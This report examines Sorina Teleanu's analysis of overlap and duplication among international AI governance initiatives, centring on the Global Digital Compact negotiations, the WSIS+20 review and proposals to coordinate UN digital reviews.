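# Sorina Teleanu on fragmentation and overlap among global AI governance initiatives

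## Who governs AI internationally, and who is Sorina Teleanu?

International AI governance is the agreements, forums, treaties and technical standards through which governments, international organisations and companies try to settle how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. No single body runs it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, published principles for AI in 2019. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published its own text in 2021. The G7, the Council of Europe, a series of summits and the UN General Assembly have since contributed further initiatives. Diplomats often complain that these efforts repeat one another. Sorina Teleanu, a Romanian analyst of digital governance, has read the texts to see where that complaint is true.

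Teleanu is Director of Knowledge at DiploFoundation, a Geneva organisation that trains diplomats and studies digital policy, according to biographies from the College of Europe and the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* (2025). She also teaches digital diplomacy at the College as a visiting professor. Earlier she advised the Romanian parliament on technology law. From 2011 to 2016 she was Romania's alternate representative on the governmental committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. She also sat on the advisory group that helps plan the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's yearly discussion forum on internet policy, and worked for its secretariat. Her experience in several of the older forums helps her compare them, but may also incline her to favour them.

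Her main work on the subject is the book *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*. The Global Digital Compact (GDC) is a non-binding UN agreement on digital cooperation, covering internet access, human rights online, data and AI. The UN Secretary-General proposed it in 2021, and member states adopted it on 22 September 2024. The two diplomats who led the talks in 2023 reported that the compact "should not duplicate existing forums and processes", according to *Global Digital Compact*, a page on DiploFoundation's online observatory, Digital Watch.

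Teleanu followed the process for 18 months, according to the Internet Society's *WEBCAST 8 NOV* (2024), and the book came out on 8 November 2024, 47 days after the adoption. Diplo's *Just-in-time publication* (2024) reprints the preface, whose writer, not Teleanu, judges that people often announce the goal of avoiding duplication but rarely pursue it.

The rest of her record is short. She wrote a detailed reading of the zero draft, the compact's first negotiating text, and has spoken at events. At a Geneva session in May 2024, she doubted that the draft duplicated very much, according to the machine-generated transcript of Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024). Much of what DiploFoundation publishes on AI is unsigned, including Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*. That piece compares national and regional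 rules to see whether they are fragmenting or converging, but it can't safely be credited to her.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

People use these three words loosely, and the question of who repeats whom makes little sense until they come apart.

Fragmentation means that AI rules and forums develop separately, with different members, definitions or requirements. For example, *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), by Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and digital policy, compares how different initiatives used the word "safety". The organisers of Britain's AI Safety Summit used it to refer to the risk of advanced systems escaping human control, while the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group, used it to refer to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. A government could endorse "AI safety" in both places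 and end up with two different agendas. Such differences can also enter the law, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, warns of "a patchwork of incompatible rules" that raises the cost of compliance.

Overlap means that two or more bodies work on the same issue, whether or not they repeat each other's work. For example, the OECD and UNESCO both have general principles for AI. The OECD also maintains a database of national AI policies, and UNESCO has a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply UNESCO's principles. A ministry could use both the database and the assessment method without duplicating work.

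Duplication is a kind of overlap in which one body repeats a task that another already performs. For example, if the G7 asks a developer to report how it tests a model, and a UN agency then sends the developer the same questions about the same model, the second questionnaire is duplication. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion in which officials and experts worried about a similar problem. One of their suggestions was a chart showing firms where compliance with one framework already satisfies most of another.

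A long list of organisations is therefore weak evidence of duplication. It can show overlap, but showing duplication requires comparing the organisations' tasks line by line.

### The main initiatives

No known map of these bodies is attributed to Teleanu, but other people have made some. The academic article *Mapping global AI governance* sorts initiatives into a two-by-two matrix by the type of actor driving them and whether they work inside existing institutions. The table below follows neither Teleanu nor that article, and its selection and headings are this report's own.

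| Initiative | Year | Members | Legal force | Main task | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | OECD members and other states that adhere | Non-binding | Shared principles and a definition of AI | Revised May 2024; still a common reference in 2026 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | 194 states | Non-binding | Ethical principles, help for states in applying them | Readiness assessment method, 2023 |
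| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | Voluntary | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Company reporting framework, in use in 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | States that join, European or not | Binding on states that ratify | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| AI summits | 2023 | Varies with the host's invitations | Political declarations, voluntary pledges | Safety at first, later a wider agenda | AI Impact Summit, February 2026 |
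| ITU's AI for Good | 2017 | UN agencies, governments, companies, researchers | None | Practical uses, skills and standards | July 2026 summit; new group on AI agents |
| GDC bodies: Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 2025 | 40 experts; all UN member states and other stakeholders | No power to bind | Assess evidence; exchange views on governance | Preliminary report and first Dialogue, July 2026 |

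The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* describes UNESCO's text as the only one that all 194 states adopted, and the Council of Europe's as the first binding international treaty on AI. UNESCO's text has nearly worldwide support but imposes no legal obligations, while the Council of Europe's treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. Merging the two to shorten the list of initiatives would mean losing either members or legal obligations.

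The OECD's principles have no legal force either, but they have been taken up more widely than most. The G20 endorsed them in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted them. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion whose participants considered the principles and the OECD's definition of AI among the closest things to a universal "anchor", a text that other texts build on.

The G7's work also relies on the OECD. In 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed an OECD report on generative AI and reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD principles. The G7 then published guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced systems. The OECD now includes the reporting framework, which companies use to describe how they manage risk, among its own resources. The two organisations have divided the work on a shared issue instead of competing.

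The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments for which the OECD already provided the secretariat, has merged into the OECD, according to ITU's list of initiatives. In 2023, Global Partners Digital predicted that some initiatives would consolidate as time and money ran short. One merger is weak evidence for that prediction, given how many new forums have opened since then.

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved to Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The latest is the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. *AI governance shifts as nations address safety and oversight* records that the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out shortly before that summit, on 3 February.

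The Seoul meeting also offers a rare test of voluntary promises, and the result was poor given how little the companies had promised. They pledged mainly to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the Paris summit. According to ITU, a civil society tracker found after the deadline that six firms had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

AI for Good is a different sort of undertaking. It is a yearly summit with a programme of projects attached, and its closest link to governance is technical standards. At the July 2026 summit the organisers announced a group that will work on trusted digital identity and on keeping AI agents accountable, ITU reports. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.)

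The two newest permanent bodies in the table grew out of the GDC. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, and eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) programme schedules the first Dialogue for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the bodies "mostly powerless" but said they could set agendas if governments use them well.

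The table leaves out many other initiatives. The EU's AI Act is binding and applies to companies abroad, but it is the law of one bloc. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have their own strategies or guidance. A separate series of conferences deals with military AI, and the engineering bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE write standards that companies may use more often than any declaration.

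### How many initiatives are there?

Who governs AI internationally depends almost entirely on what one counts. Global Partners Digital found more than 50 active international initiatives in 2023, with nearly as many organisations or forums behind them. The count includes UN processes, groupings of states, industry schemes, observatories and efforts that mainly produce reports or host events. Nearly a quarter of the initiatives came from within the UN. Only two, the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act, aimed at binding rules across borders. The group last updated its research in February 2026, but the published text still describes the Global Digital Compact as under negotiation, so the count reflects the situation in 2023.

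Two years later, ITU listed some 40 multilateral initiatives and, separately, some 20 national ones, as of June 2025. ITU describes its list as indicative and incomplete, and it groups documents by organisation or region, so the smaller number is not evidence of a decline. Its single entry for the OECD, for example, covers the AI Principles, a policy observatory, a system for classifying AI, a study of language models and a set of capability indicators. Counting every item separately would give a total far above 40.

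Counts of documents are much higher. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* cites datasets with over 600 "soft law" programmes (non-binding rules and guidance) and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. An ITU briefing (2026) reports over 870 AI standards and technical documents from six named standards bodies and others like them. The standards totals probably differ because their compilers defined "AI-related" differently.

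Tanner and colleagues report a different kind of measure, from a draft study titled *Decoding AI Governance*. *Decoding AI Governance* sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and identifies eight layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. By this measure, the field has gained new kinds of instruments as well as more of the existing kinds.

These figures give an idea of the burden, though none is a count of duplicates. Some participants in the April 2026 discussion argued that reconciling overlapping obligations is hardest for small organisations and public bodies. The participants also broadly agreed that the number of instruments is not a problem in itself, since some disorder is natural while people work towards shared norms. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further, arguing that incompatible national rules are the new reality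 and that companies should learn to work with them. That advice is easier to follow for a company with a legal department than for a foreign ministry with one official on digital policy. Global Partners Digital observed that in 2023 European and American actors led most of the key initiatives.

### The newest entrants

Two more texts arrived in the autumn of 2026, both about frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

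Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. The Finnish president's office reported in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed. A day later, the signatories were leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission, according to the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The signatories want companies to carry out mandatory tests on models before release and to let qualified outsiders assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.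 The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote.

The second text came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. (Some press reports gave six countries and ten companies.)

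The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and better systems for sharing information and issuing warnings. Developers promise to build in ways to shut down their models. The commitment to outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

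The two groups are an example of fragmentation because their members and requirements differ. The September group wants mandatory testing, while the Paris group agreed to something looser and included the companies. The groups also overlap, since Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. It is harder to tell whether they duplicate each other. The Paris signatories cite the September call, the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and say they will build on existing frameworks. Both groups want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they would duplicate each other if each set up its own channel for the same reports. So far, the Government of the Netherlands' text records only an agreement to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

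## Where does Teleanu find duplication, and where does she not?

On 30 May 2024 Teleanu shared a platform in Geneva with Renata Dwan, special adviser to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. The occasion was a week of meetings on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in 2003 and 2005 to agree how digital technology should serve development. Several bodies still follow up the summit's decisions, mostly from Geneva, and diplomats there worried that the Global Digital Compact, then under negotiation in New York, would repeat their work. Teleanu remarked that people kept talking about duplication and asked, "where exactly is that duplication?" There wasn't much, she thought, because there wasn't much in the draft that was new. (Digital Watch's machine-made transcript sometimes puts one speaker's words under another's name, so only short phrases are safe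 to quote.)

Teleanu's answer in Geneva implies a test for duplication, which is to list what a text would newly create and check whether an existing body already does each job. She began going through the new items aloud, without presenting this as a formal procedure.

Her slides from two days earlier, *WSIS Backgrounder* (Teleanu, 2024), follow the same steps at greater length. She first maps who does what under WSIS. For example, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) reviews progress, and UNGIS, a group of UN agencies, coordinates its members' work. She then goes through the compact objective by objective, marks every change from the zero draft in red, and charts the proposed bodies beside the existing ones. Next to the commitments on online safety she asks, "Is there anything there that was not said before?"

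Her slides include the general remark "Several NEW things", which seems to contradict what she said in Geneva. The two statements are consistent if she meant that the new bodies were few compared with the dozens of commitments around them.

### Her list against the draft

The text under negotiation was the first revision. The Swedish and Zambian ambassadors who led the talks sent it to governments on 15 May, as their letter shows (United Nations, 2024). Governments were due to read it section by section on 6 and 7 June, according to IISD (2024), a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

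In Geneva, Teleanu first listed a high-level meeting, to be held in New York in two years, to review how governments had carried out the compact. On AI, she mentioned a contact group and a scientific panel, whose job she described as reaching consensus on risks. Dwan corrected her, saying that the panel was less about risk than about helping all countries follow trends in new technology, and that the second proposal was a yearly global dialogue on how countries govern AI. Dwan also named a third proposal that Teleanu hadn't mentioned, a fund for AI and sustainable development. Teleanu then added a last item, a process on data governance in the General Assembly.

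Digital Watch's copy of the first revision supports Teleanu on two of the three AI points. The panel's tasks included assessing risks and opportunities, and a nearby paragraph contained a commitment to "promote scientific consensus". The yearly meeting in that revision was a contact group of government experts on AI safety and governance. Dwan's description was closer to the zero draft, in which the meeting was a dialogue that also included companies, academics and civil society. The dialogue returned in the second revision four weeks later. Dwan was right about the fund, though Teleanu knew about it, since her slides had listed it.

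A diplomat looking for duplication would need to know whether the negotiators had in mind a contact group or a dialogue. A contact group of government safety officials would most resemble the AI summits, while a dialogue open to everyone would most resemble the Internet Governance Forum. In late May, even the envoy's adviser and a specialist reader described the proposal differently.

Counts of the new bodies varied too. Komaitis (2024), in *The GDC zero draft*, found five. Konstantinos Komaitis is a fellow at DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, and he was writing eight days after the zero draft came out. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, also gave five examples in CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, but with the yearly dialogue in place of the fund. Combining these lists with Teleanu's gives seven:

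| New item | Zero draft, April 2024 | First revision, May 2024 | Among Komaitis's five? | Who raised it on 30 May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel | AI only; reports every six months | AI and other emerging technologies; no fixed interval | Yes | Teleanu |
| Yearly AI meeting | Dialogue open to non-governmental experts | Contact group of government experts | No | Teleanu |
| AI fund | $100 million target | $100 million initial amount | Yes | Dwan |
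| Data governance process | Two existing UN commissions in charge | General Assembly in charge | Yes | Teleanu |
| Human rights advisory service | Secretary-General to draft a proposal | Within the UN human rights office, on voluntary funding | Yes | Teleanu, in passing |
| Coordination office | New office in the UN Secretariat | Same, absorbing the technology envoy's office | Yes | Dwan |
| High-level review of the compact | Every two years | One meeting, in the 2026–27 session | No | Teleanu |

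The count of seven is still a matter of judgement. It excludes smaller tasks, such as a yearly progress report and a new policy track at the Internet Governance Forum, because they would add to the work of existing institutions without creating new ones.

### Does another body already do the job?

The next table applies the second half of the test to the AI and data items in the first revision. The verdicts in the last column are not Teleanu's.

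| New item | Nearest existing body | What is the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel | The International AI Safety Report, outside the UN | Part of the task: both assess risks, but the panel would also assess opportunities |
| Contact group | The AI summits | Much of the task, but not the membership |
| AI fund | UN training schemes, such as ITU's; the digital arm of the UN's Joint SDG Fund | Part of the task: training, but the fund would also support computing power and datasets |
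| Data governance process | CSTD and the UN Statistical Commission | The topic, and possibly the task; membership is wider, since every UN member sits in the General Assembly |

None of the four is a plain duplicate, which broadly supports Teleanu. The data process comes closest, and she reported concern in Geneva about it because the CSTD already had work to do on data governance.

That problem was new in the first revision. In the zero draft, which Digital Watch also reproduces, the CSTD and the Statistical Commission would have convened the talks on data themselves. The ambassadors dropped that arrangement and proposed instead that the President of the General Assembly appoint two diplomats to start discussions on a "framework for international data governance". Teleanu's slides record the deletion, and Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024)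 lists the Assembly's process among the main changes.

The job had also grown. The two commissions would have worked out common definitions and standards for reusing data for the public good. The Assembly's process would build on their work and cover how people collect, store, process and transfer data, how national systems could work together, and how data could move safely across borders, with the aim of consensus by 2030. The work would overlap without duplication if the commissions did the technical groundwork and the Assembly negotiated the politics, but not if both drafted principles. The wording allowed for either, so Teleanu had found a risk of duplication.

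The negotiators later backed away from the Assembly's process. In the second revision, of 26 June, they postponed the deadline for appointing the two diplomats and replaced "framework" with the vaguer "arrangements", according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). In the final compact, they gave the work to the CSTD.

The coordination office may also have duplicated existing work, though Teleanu didn't raise it in the session. It would have absorbed the technology envoy's office, avoiding one overlap. But her slides describe UNGIS as a mechanism for coordinating UN agencies on WSIS, and the first revision doesn't mention UNGIS. Although the coordination office's remit was broader, covering all digital and emerging technology, agencies could still have ended up reporting on the same projects to both the office and UNGIS.

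Teleanu also doesn't say whether her test goes by a body's mandate or by what the body does in practice. She notes in her slides that the Internet Governance Forum's founding mandate includes identifying emerging issues and making recommendations where appropriate, and that people often ignore this part. A new panel that looks for emerging technologies would therefore overlap with the forum on paper, but in practice it might do work that the forum doesn't. For a government deciding whether to fund such a panel, practice is probably the better guide, although using it can reward institutions for neglecting their duties.

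### How the book reads a negotiation

Her book applies this kind of reading to the whole negotiation. The best public description of its method is the unsigned preface that Diplo reprinted. Teleanu invited its writer, so its praise isn't independent. According to the preface, Teleanu compares successive drafts to find where governments disagreed. She traces phrases back to earlier UN texts, since stuck negotiators often fall back on "agreed language", wording that governments have already accepted elsewhere. She also uses colour to separate fact from interpretation.

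In one example from the slides, the zero draft gave the Internet Governance Forum a role in keeping the internet "universal, free and secure", while the first revision made it the central forum for governments and others to discuss internet public policy. Teleanu called the new wording "Tunis language", after the 2005 WSIS agreement that created the forum. She quoted the ambassadors' explanation that they did not want to prejudge the UN's twenty-year review of WSIS, due in 2025, which would consider the forum's mandate. The change looks more like a decision to leave the forum's role unchanged than a promotion, though a reader might miss this without the 2005 text.

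Comparing drafts helps find duplication because similarly worded mandates often describe the same job. But two bodies with differently worded mandates can still send governments the same questionnaire, and comparing drafts won't reveal that.

The slides also separate her opinions from the record, with different boxes for the commitments, the main changes and her "reflections". Anyone can check the first two against the published drafts. The drafts also support the preface's claim that concrete targets became fewer as the talks went on. The second revision dropped both the target for internet speed and the fund's $100 million.

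### Few duplicates, many meetings

Komaitis's concerns about the new bodies apply whether or not two bodies do the same work. His main objection was that they would need energy and money, and would "end up stretching everyone involved thin", especially civil society groups that already struggled to keep up. He also feared that bodies set up in haste could strengthen governments' control over internet decisions.

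Elsewhere in the same article, Komaitis did complain of duplication, writing that the zero draft left out ITU's twenty years of work following up WSIS. By the time Teleanu spoke, the ambassadors had partly addressed this complaint. The connectivity targets now built on ITU's work, and the yearly WSIS Forum had a role in carrying out the compact. Fiona Alexander, writing on an ICANN mailing list on 16 May, thought the first revision "definitely seems better at recognizing existing efforts", though it still had some new things on AI. Chris (2024), replying to her, was less happy because he felt that companies and civil society were increasingly just guests in governments' processes. Some of the disagreement between Komaitis and Teleanu therefore comes from timing, since she spoke seven weeks after he wrote and the draft had been revised once in between.

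Even without duplication, new bodies add to a ministry's workload because it must prepare for more meetings, some of them held before the bodies exist. Under the first revision, the General Assembly session that began in September 2024 would have had to settle the panel's terms and the contact group's format, start the data talks and consider a plan for the coordination office. The WSIS review was also due in 2025. In the following session, diplomats would have negotiated the format of the compact's review. These tasks are all different, but a small mission would still have to skip some of them.

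The ambassadors originally scheduled the first reading of the zero draft for 12 April, eleven days after they published it. Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, asked for more time so that delegations could consult their governments, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). It also wanted to look more closely at the number of new proposals for follow-up. The reading took place on 2 and 3 May.

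At the Geneva session a delegate made the same complaint more bluntly. He said that UNESCO, ITU and the Secretary-General's advisory body were all working on AI, and now there was the compact as well. His country was "very confused" about where to be represented and would prefer a single body for all technology. Dwan referred to him as an Indian colleague. If she was right, the complaint came from one of the world's largest countries, which suggests that the problem goes beyond a shortage of staff.

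Dwan replied that no single body could handle all digital policy, because it affects health, farming and the environment. She offered the coordination office as a partial remedy and doubted that the number of events would fall. She was probably right about the single body. Such a body might spare diplomats some travel, but each subject would still need its own experts, and governments would still have to send someone who understood it.

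The location of the talks adds to the workload. A diplomat from Belgium's French-speaking community said that colleagues in New York had to ask the Geneva missions many questions before they could negotiate, because the expertise was in Geneva. Henri Monceau, who chaired the session, recalled that delegations in New York had told him they had no digital experts and very few staff. Moving data governance from the CSTD to the General Assembly would have given every country a seat, but many delegates would have needed help from Geneva.

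Teleanu accepted much of this. She said that separate reviews of the compact, of WSIS and of the UN's 2030 development goals could overload missions that lack capacity, and she wanted more coordination among the three.

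## How could the overlapping UN reviews be coordinated?

Governments review the Global Digital Compact, WSIS and the 2030 Agenda (the UN's plan to meet 17 development goals by 2030) separately, although much of their content overlaps. At the Geneva session in May 2024, Dwan gave the example of digital skills, where a target in the compact is also part of the development goal on education. A ministry could have to report on the same training programme three times, the kind of overload Teleanu feared for small missions.

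The compact alone would have created a lot of follow-up work. A chart in Teleanu's slides shows how the UN would follow up the compact's first revision. The yearly UN forum on the development goals would monitor connectivity, the Human Rights Council would track safety and rights online, and the CSTD could help with the digital economy. This would be in addition to the yearly progress report, the Internet Governance Forum's policy track and the high-level review.

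### When each review falls due

Accounts differ on the date of the compact's review, probably because negotiators changed it. The first revision, which Digital Watch reproduces, set the meeting for the General Assembly's 81st session, from September 2026 to September 2027. The final text, quoted on the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* page, moved it to the 82nd session, which runs until September 2028. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded the twenty-year review of WSIS (WSIS+20), narrowed the date to the part of that session "in 2027", meaning between September and December.

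The delay helped small missions because diplomats would not have to negotiate the format of the compact's review in the same Assembly session as the WSIS+20 outcome, as the first revision had proposed. The final text schedules the negotiations on the review's format one session later.

| Date | Process | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | WSIS | Governments conclude the twenty-year review |
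| April 2026 | WSIS and the compact | UN agencies present a joint roadmap to the CSTD |
| Mid-2026 | Compact | The UN begins collecting data for a progress report |
| September 2026 to September 2027 | Compact | Diplomats negotiate the format of the review |
| 2027 | WSIS | The CSTD receives plans for each area of WSIS work, a study of financing and a review of indicators |
| September to December 2027 | Compact | High-level review |
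| 2030 | 2030 Agenda | High-level review, with the WSIS+20 outcome as one input |
| 2035 | WSIS | Next overall review |

The reviews are most crowded in 2027, and governments themselves requested some of the additional reporting, with the stated aim of improving coordination. They did make WSIS reporting less frequent. Teleanu's slides list annual reports and annual resolutions on WSIS, but under the December 2025 resolution the Secretary-General will report every two years, and the CSTD and its parent body, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), will consider the report on the same cycle.

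### What Teleanu proposed

Teleanu briefly suggested remedies at the Geneva session, according to Digital Watch's machine-made transcript. She wanted "a bit more coordination" among the three reviews but didn't specify how. On data governance, she suggested stronger connections between the proposed General Assembly process and the CSTD.

An audience member asked Teleanu what she hoped for from WSIS+20. She answered that governments should work out what they had achieved, what they hadn't, and what still needed doing. She didn't want them to renegotiate the 2003 and 2005 agreements, which would be "painful for everyone". She also asked how the international community would help countries and local communities carry out goals that diplomats set in New York and Geneva. She said she had no very straightforward answer, but wanted the discussion to be more practical.

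Teleanu then made what she called "a stupid suggestion", which was to put all the documents through an AI system and produce a single one with goals and concrete actions. The transcript mistakenly lists part of this under the chairman's name as well as hers. The suggestion makes more sense as a complaint about the number of documents than as a plan, because governments would still have to approve the merged text and would probably reopen the WSIS agreements that she wanted them to leave alone.

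The preface to Teleanu's book, reprinted by Diplo, credits the book with practical insights on avoiding duplication but doesn't list them. Teleanu has no known signed assessment of the WSIS+20 outcome, so the verdicts below are not hers. There is no evidence that her remarks influenced what governments did.

### Data governance went to the CSTD

Governments adopted this remedy more fully than the others. In the final compact, they assigned the work to the CSTD, and by July 2025 the commission had launched a working group on the fundamental principles of data governance that included non-governmental members. Ángel González Sanz, speaking for the commission's secretariat, described the group at a session on aligning the compact with WSIS, according to a transcript from UN DESA, the UN's economic and social affairs department.

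Governments noted the group's existence in the December 2025 resolution and did not set up a second data process under WSIS. Keeping the work in an existing commission removed the overlap that had worried people in Geneva, but it did not settle how much governments were willing to agree on. The group's task is also more modest than the Assembly's would have been. It is to hold a dialogue on data governance as it affects development, rather than seek consensus by 2030. The dialogue may include recommendations on how national arrangements could work together.

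### Taking stock of WSIS

Governments also left the old agreements largely alone. They reaffirmed the 2003 and 2005 texts and kept the 11 "action lines", which are areas of work, such as infrastructure and access to information, that particular UN agencies facilitate. The main change was to make the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body. The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 the UN swallows the IGF* (2025) called this the only notable thing about the outcome. The remark was a complaint from critics of the UN process, but the outcome was close to a success for anyone who, like Teleanu, wanted to avoid a painful renegotiation.

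Her request for a stocktake was only partly met. Governments recorded that internet use rose from just over 15 per cent of people in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. They also admitted a large gap, with 94 per cent of people online in high-income countries but only 23 per cent in low-income ones. These numbers don't show which action lines worked, or whether WSIS contributed to the increase.

Governments left the more detailed work to the agencies. The facilitators of each action line must write a roadmap linking their work to the compact and the development goals, with possible targets and indicators, and report to the CSTD in 2027. The European Union had proposed such roadmaps. At the July 2025 session, Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission argued that the roadmaps would bring the compact's principles into WSIS so that governments could have "one conversation". He suggested that agencies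 present them at the WSIS Forum, which already meets every year.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, was cautious about reopening texts for a different reason. He wanted to keep the compact's language on issues like human rights from being "negotiated down" in a worse political climate. Leaving agreed language alone can save diplomats time, but also protect wording that some of them would now like to change.

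### Linking the reviews

The CSTD made the first formal push to bring the compact and WSIS together. In April 2025 its members voted 33 to 1 for a draft resolution on WSIS, with the United States opposed, according to Digital Watch's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation*. ECOSOC adopted it on 29 July by consensus and without discussion. The resolution recommended that the WSIS+20 negotiators build the compact's commitments into the action lines, strengthen the CSTD, and expand the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS). It also recommended that UNGIS write a joint roadmap for WSIS and the compact.

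The negotiators adopted most of these proposals in December. They invited UNGIS to admit more UN bodies, gave it a chair that rotates every year, and asked for the roadmap by the CSTD's 2026 session. The compact's 2027 review will use contributions from the CSTD, the Internet Governance Forum and the action line facilitators. Governments also encouraged those attending the review to consider how well the compact and WSIS fit together. The WSIS+20 outcome will contribute to the 2030 Agenda's review.

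Teleanu's first remedy has therefore been partly adopted. One of the links predates her remarks. As she noted in her slides, governments decided in 2015 that the WSIS+20 outcome should feed into the 2030 Agenda's review. The reviews also remain separate meetings, in 2027, 2030 and 2035. In Geneva, an audience member had wondered whether 2030 would be a better time for a major rethink, since both the compact and WSIS were supposed to serve the development goals. Dwan replied that the timing of the compact's review might "potentially" need rethinking. Governments kept the separate dates, which gives them an earlier chance to correct mistakes in a fast-moving field but does not reduce the number of meetings for small missions.

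UNGIS presented its roadmap to the CSTD on 20 April 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain. The roadmap builds on a December 2024 matrix in which UNGIS matched the compact's objectives and commitments with existing WSIS activities. It specifies individual activities so that agencies don't duplicate work under the compact and WSIS. The roadmap is the nearest existing equivalent to Teleanu's merged document, but it links the texts without changing their wording.

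A roadmap can show which agency does what, but it can't make an agency give anything up, even a project that is duplicated elsewhere. UNGIS has 31 member organisations and 21 observers, by DENIC's count, and governments asked it to prepare the roadmap within existing mandates and resources.

The overlap between UNGIS and the compact's coordination office also remained. In the December resolution, governments described UNGIS as the UN's mechanism for "policy coherence and programme coordination on digital matters". They also noted that the coordination office had been created, as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, to help coordinate digital cooperation across the UN. The office is supposed to work closely with existing mechanisms, but governments didn't divide the job between it and UNGIS. In July 2025, Gill mentioned another group, a temporary one on digital technologies that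 he co-chaired with the head of ITU. On paper, the office and UNGIS are a clearer case of duplication than any of the AI bodies in the 2024 drafts.

Because UNGIS's members are intergovernmental organisations, some people also fear that strengthening it will increase governments' influence at the expense of companies, civil society and technical experts. A proposal to add an advisory group drawn from these outsiders failed in the December negotiations. On 14 May 2026 UNGIS decided instead to create a consultation group of 15 to 20 members. The group may make UNGIS more open, but it also adds four meetings a year, three online and one in person.

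### Help for local communities

Governments did the least about the last of Teleanu's remedies. They called for more technical assistance and training, particularly from the UN's regional commissions, and asked UN agencies to set up a fellowship on AI for government officials, but committed no specific sum to either. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), governments compromised on financing by acknowledging the problem and inviting ITU to set up a task force within UNGIS. The task force will study the gaps and make recommendations to the CSTD in 2027, again within existing resources.

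That is partial adoption at best. Teleanu had asked what outsiders would concretely do to help communities meet the goals set for them, and a study of financing does not by itself train officials or connect schools. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, similarly argued at the July 2025 session that discussions about how to run reviews matter only if they deliver results in communities. He pointed to existing projects that bring digital identity and health services to remote places, but the difficulty is paying for more of them.

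### One house or several?

Dwan's objection to a single "house" for all digital policy applies mainly to the delegate who had asked for one, since none of Teleanu's serious remedies would create it. Dwan would set priorities centrally and leave most of the implementation to regions, countries and partnerships, with a periodic high-level review to maintain political attention. The existing division of labour in WSIS supports her. Teleanu's slides show the World Health Organization leading on digital health, the Food and Agriculture Organization on digital farming and the International Labour Organization on digital employment.

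In a paper circulated in June 2025, the Internet Governance Project proposed a more drastic way to reduce the number of processes by ending WSIS altogether. That would have removed one review, but governments already planned to use WSIS bodies for much of the compact's follow-up. They would have needed to keep those bodies under another name or replace them.

The opposite complaint, that the UN still has too many competing forums, continued after the December agreement. At EuroDIG, a European conference on internet policy in Brussels in May 2026, several speakers warned that the growing number of forums risked duplication, confusion and waste, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026). Kleiner again argued for consolidating the work through WSIS. Guilherme Canela thought the compact and WSIS could coexist, with the compact setting broad goals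 and WSIS providing the means to carry them out.

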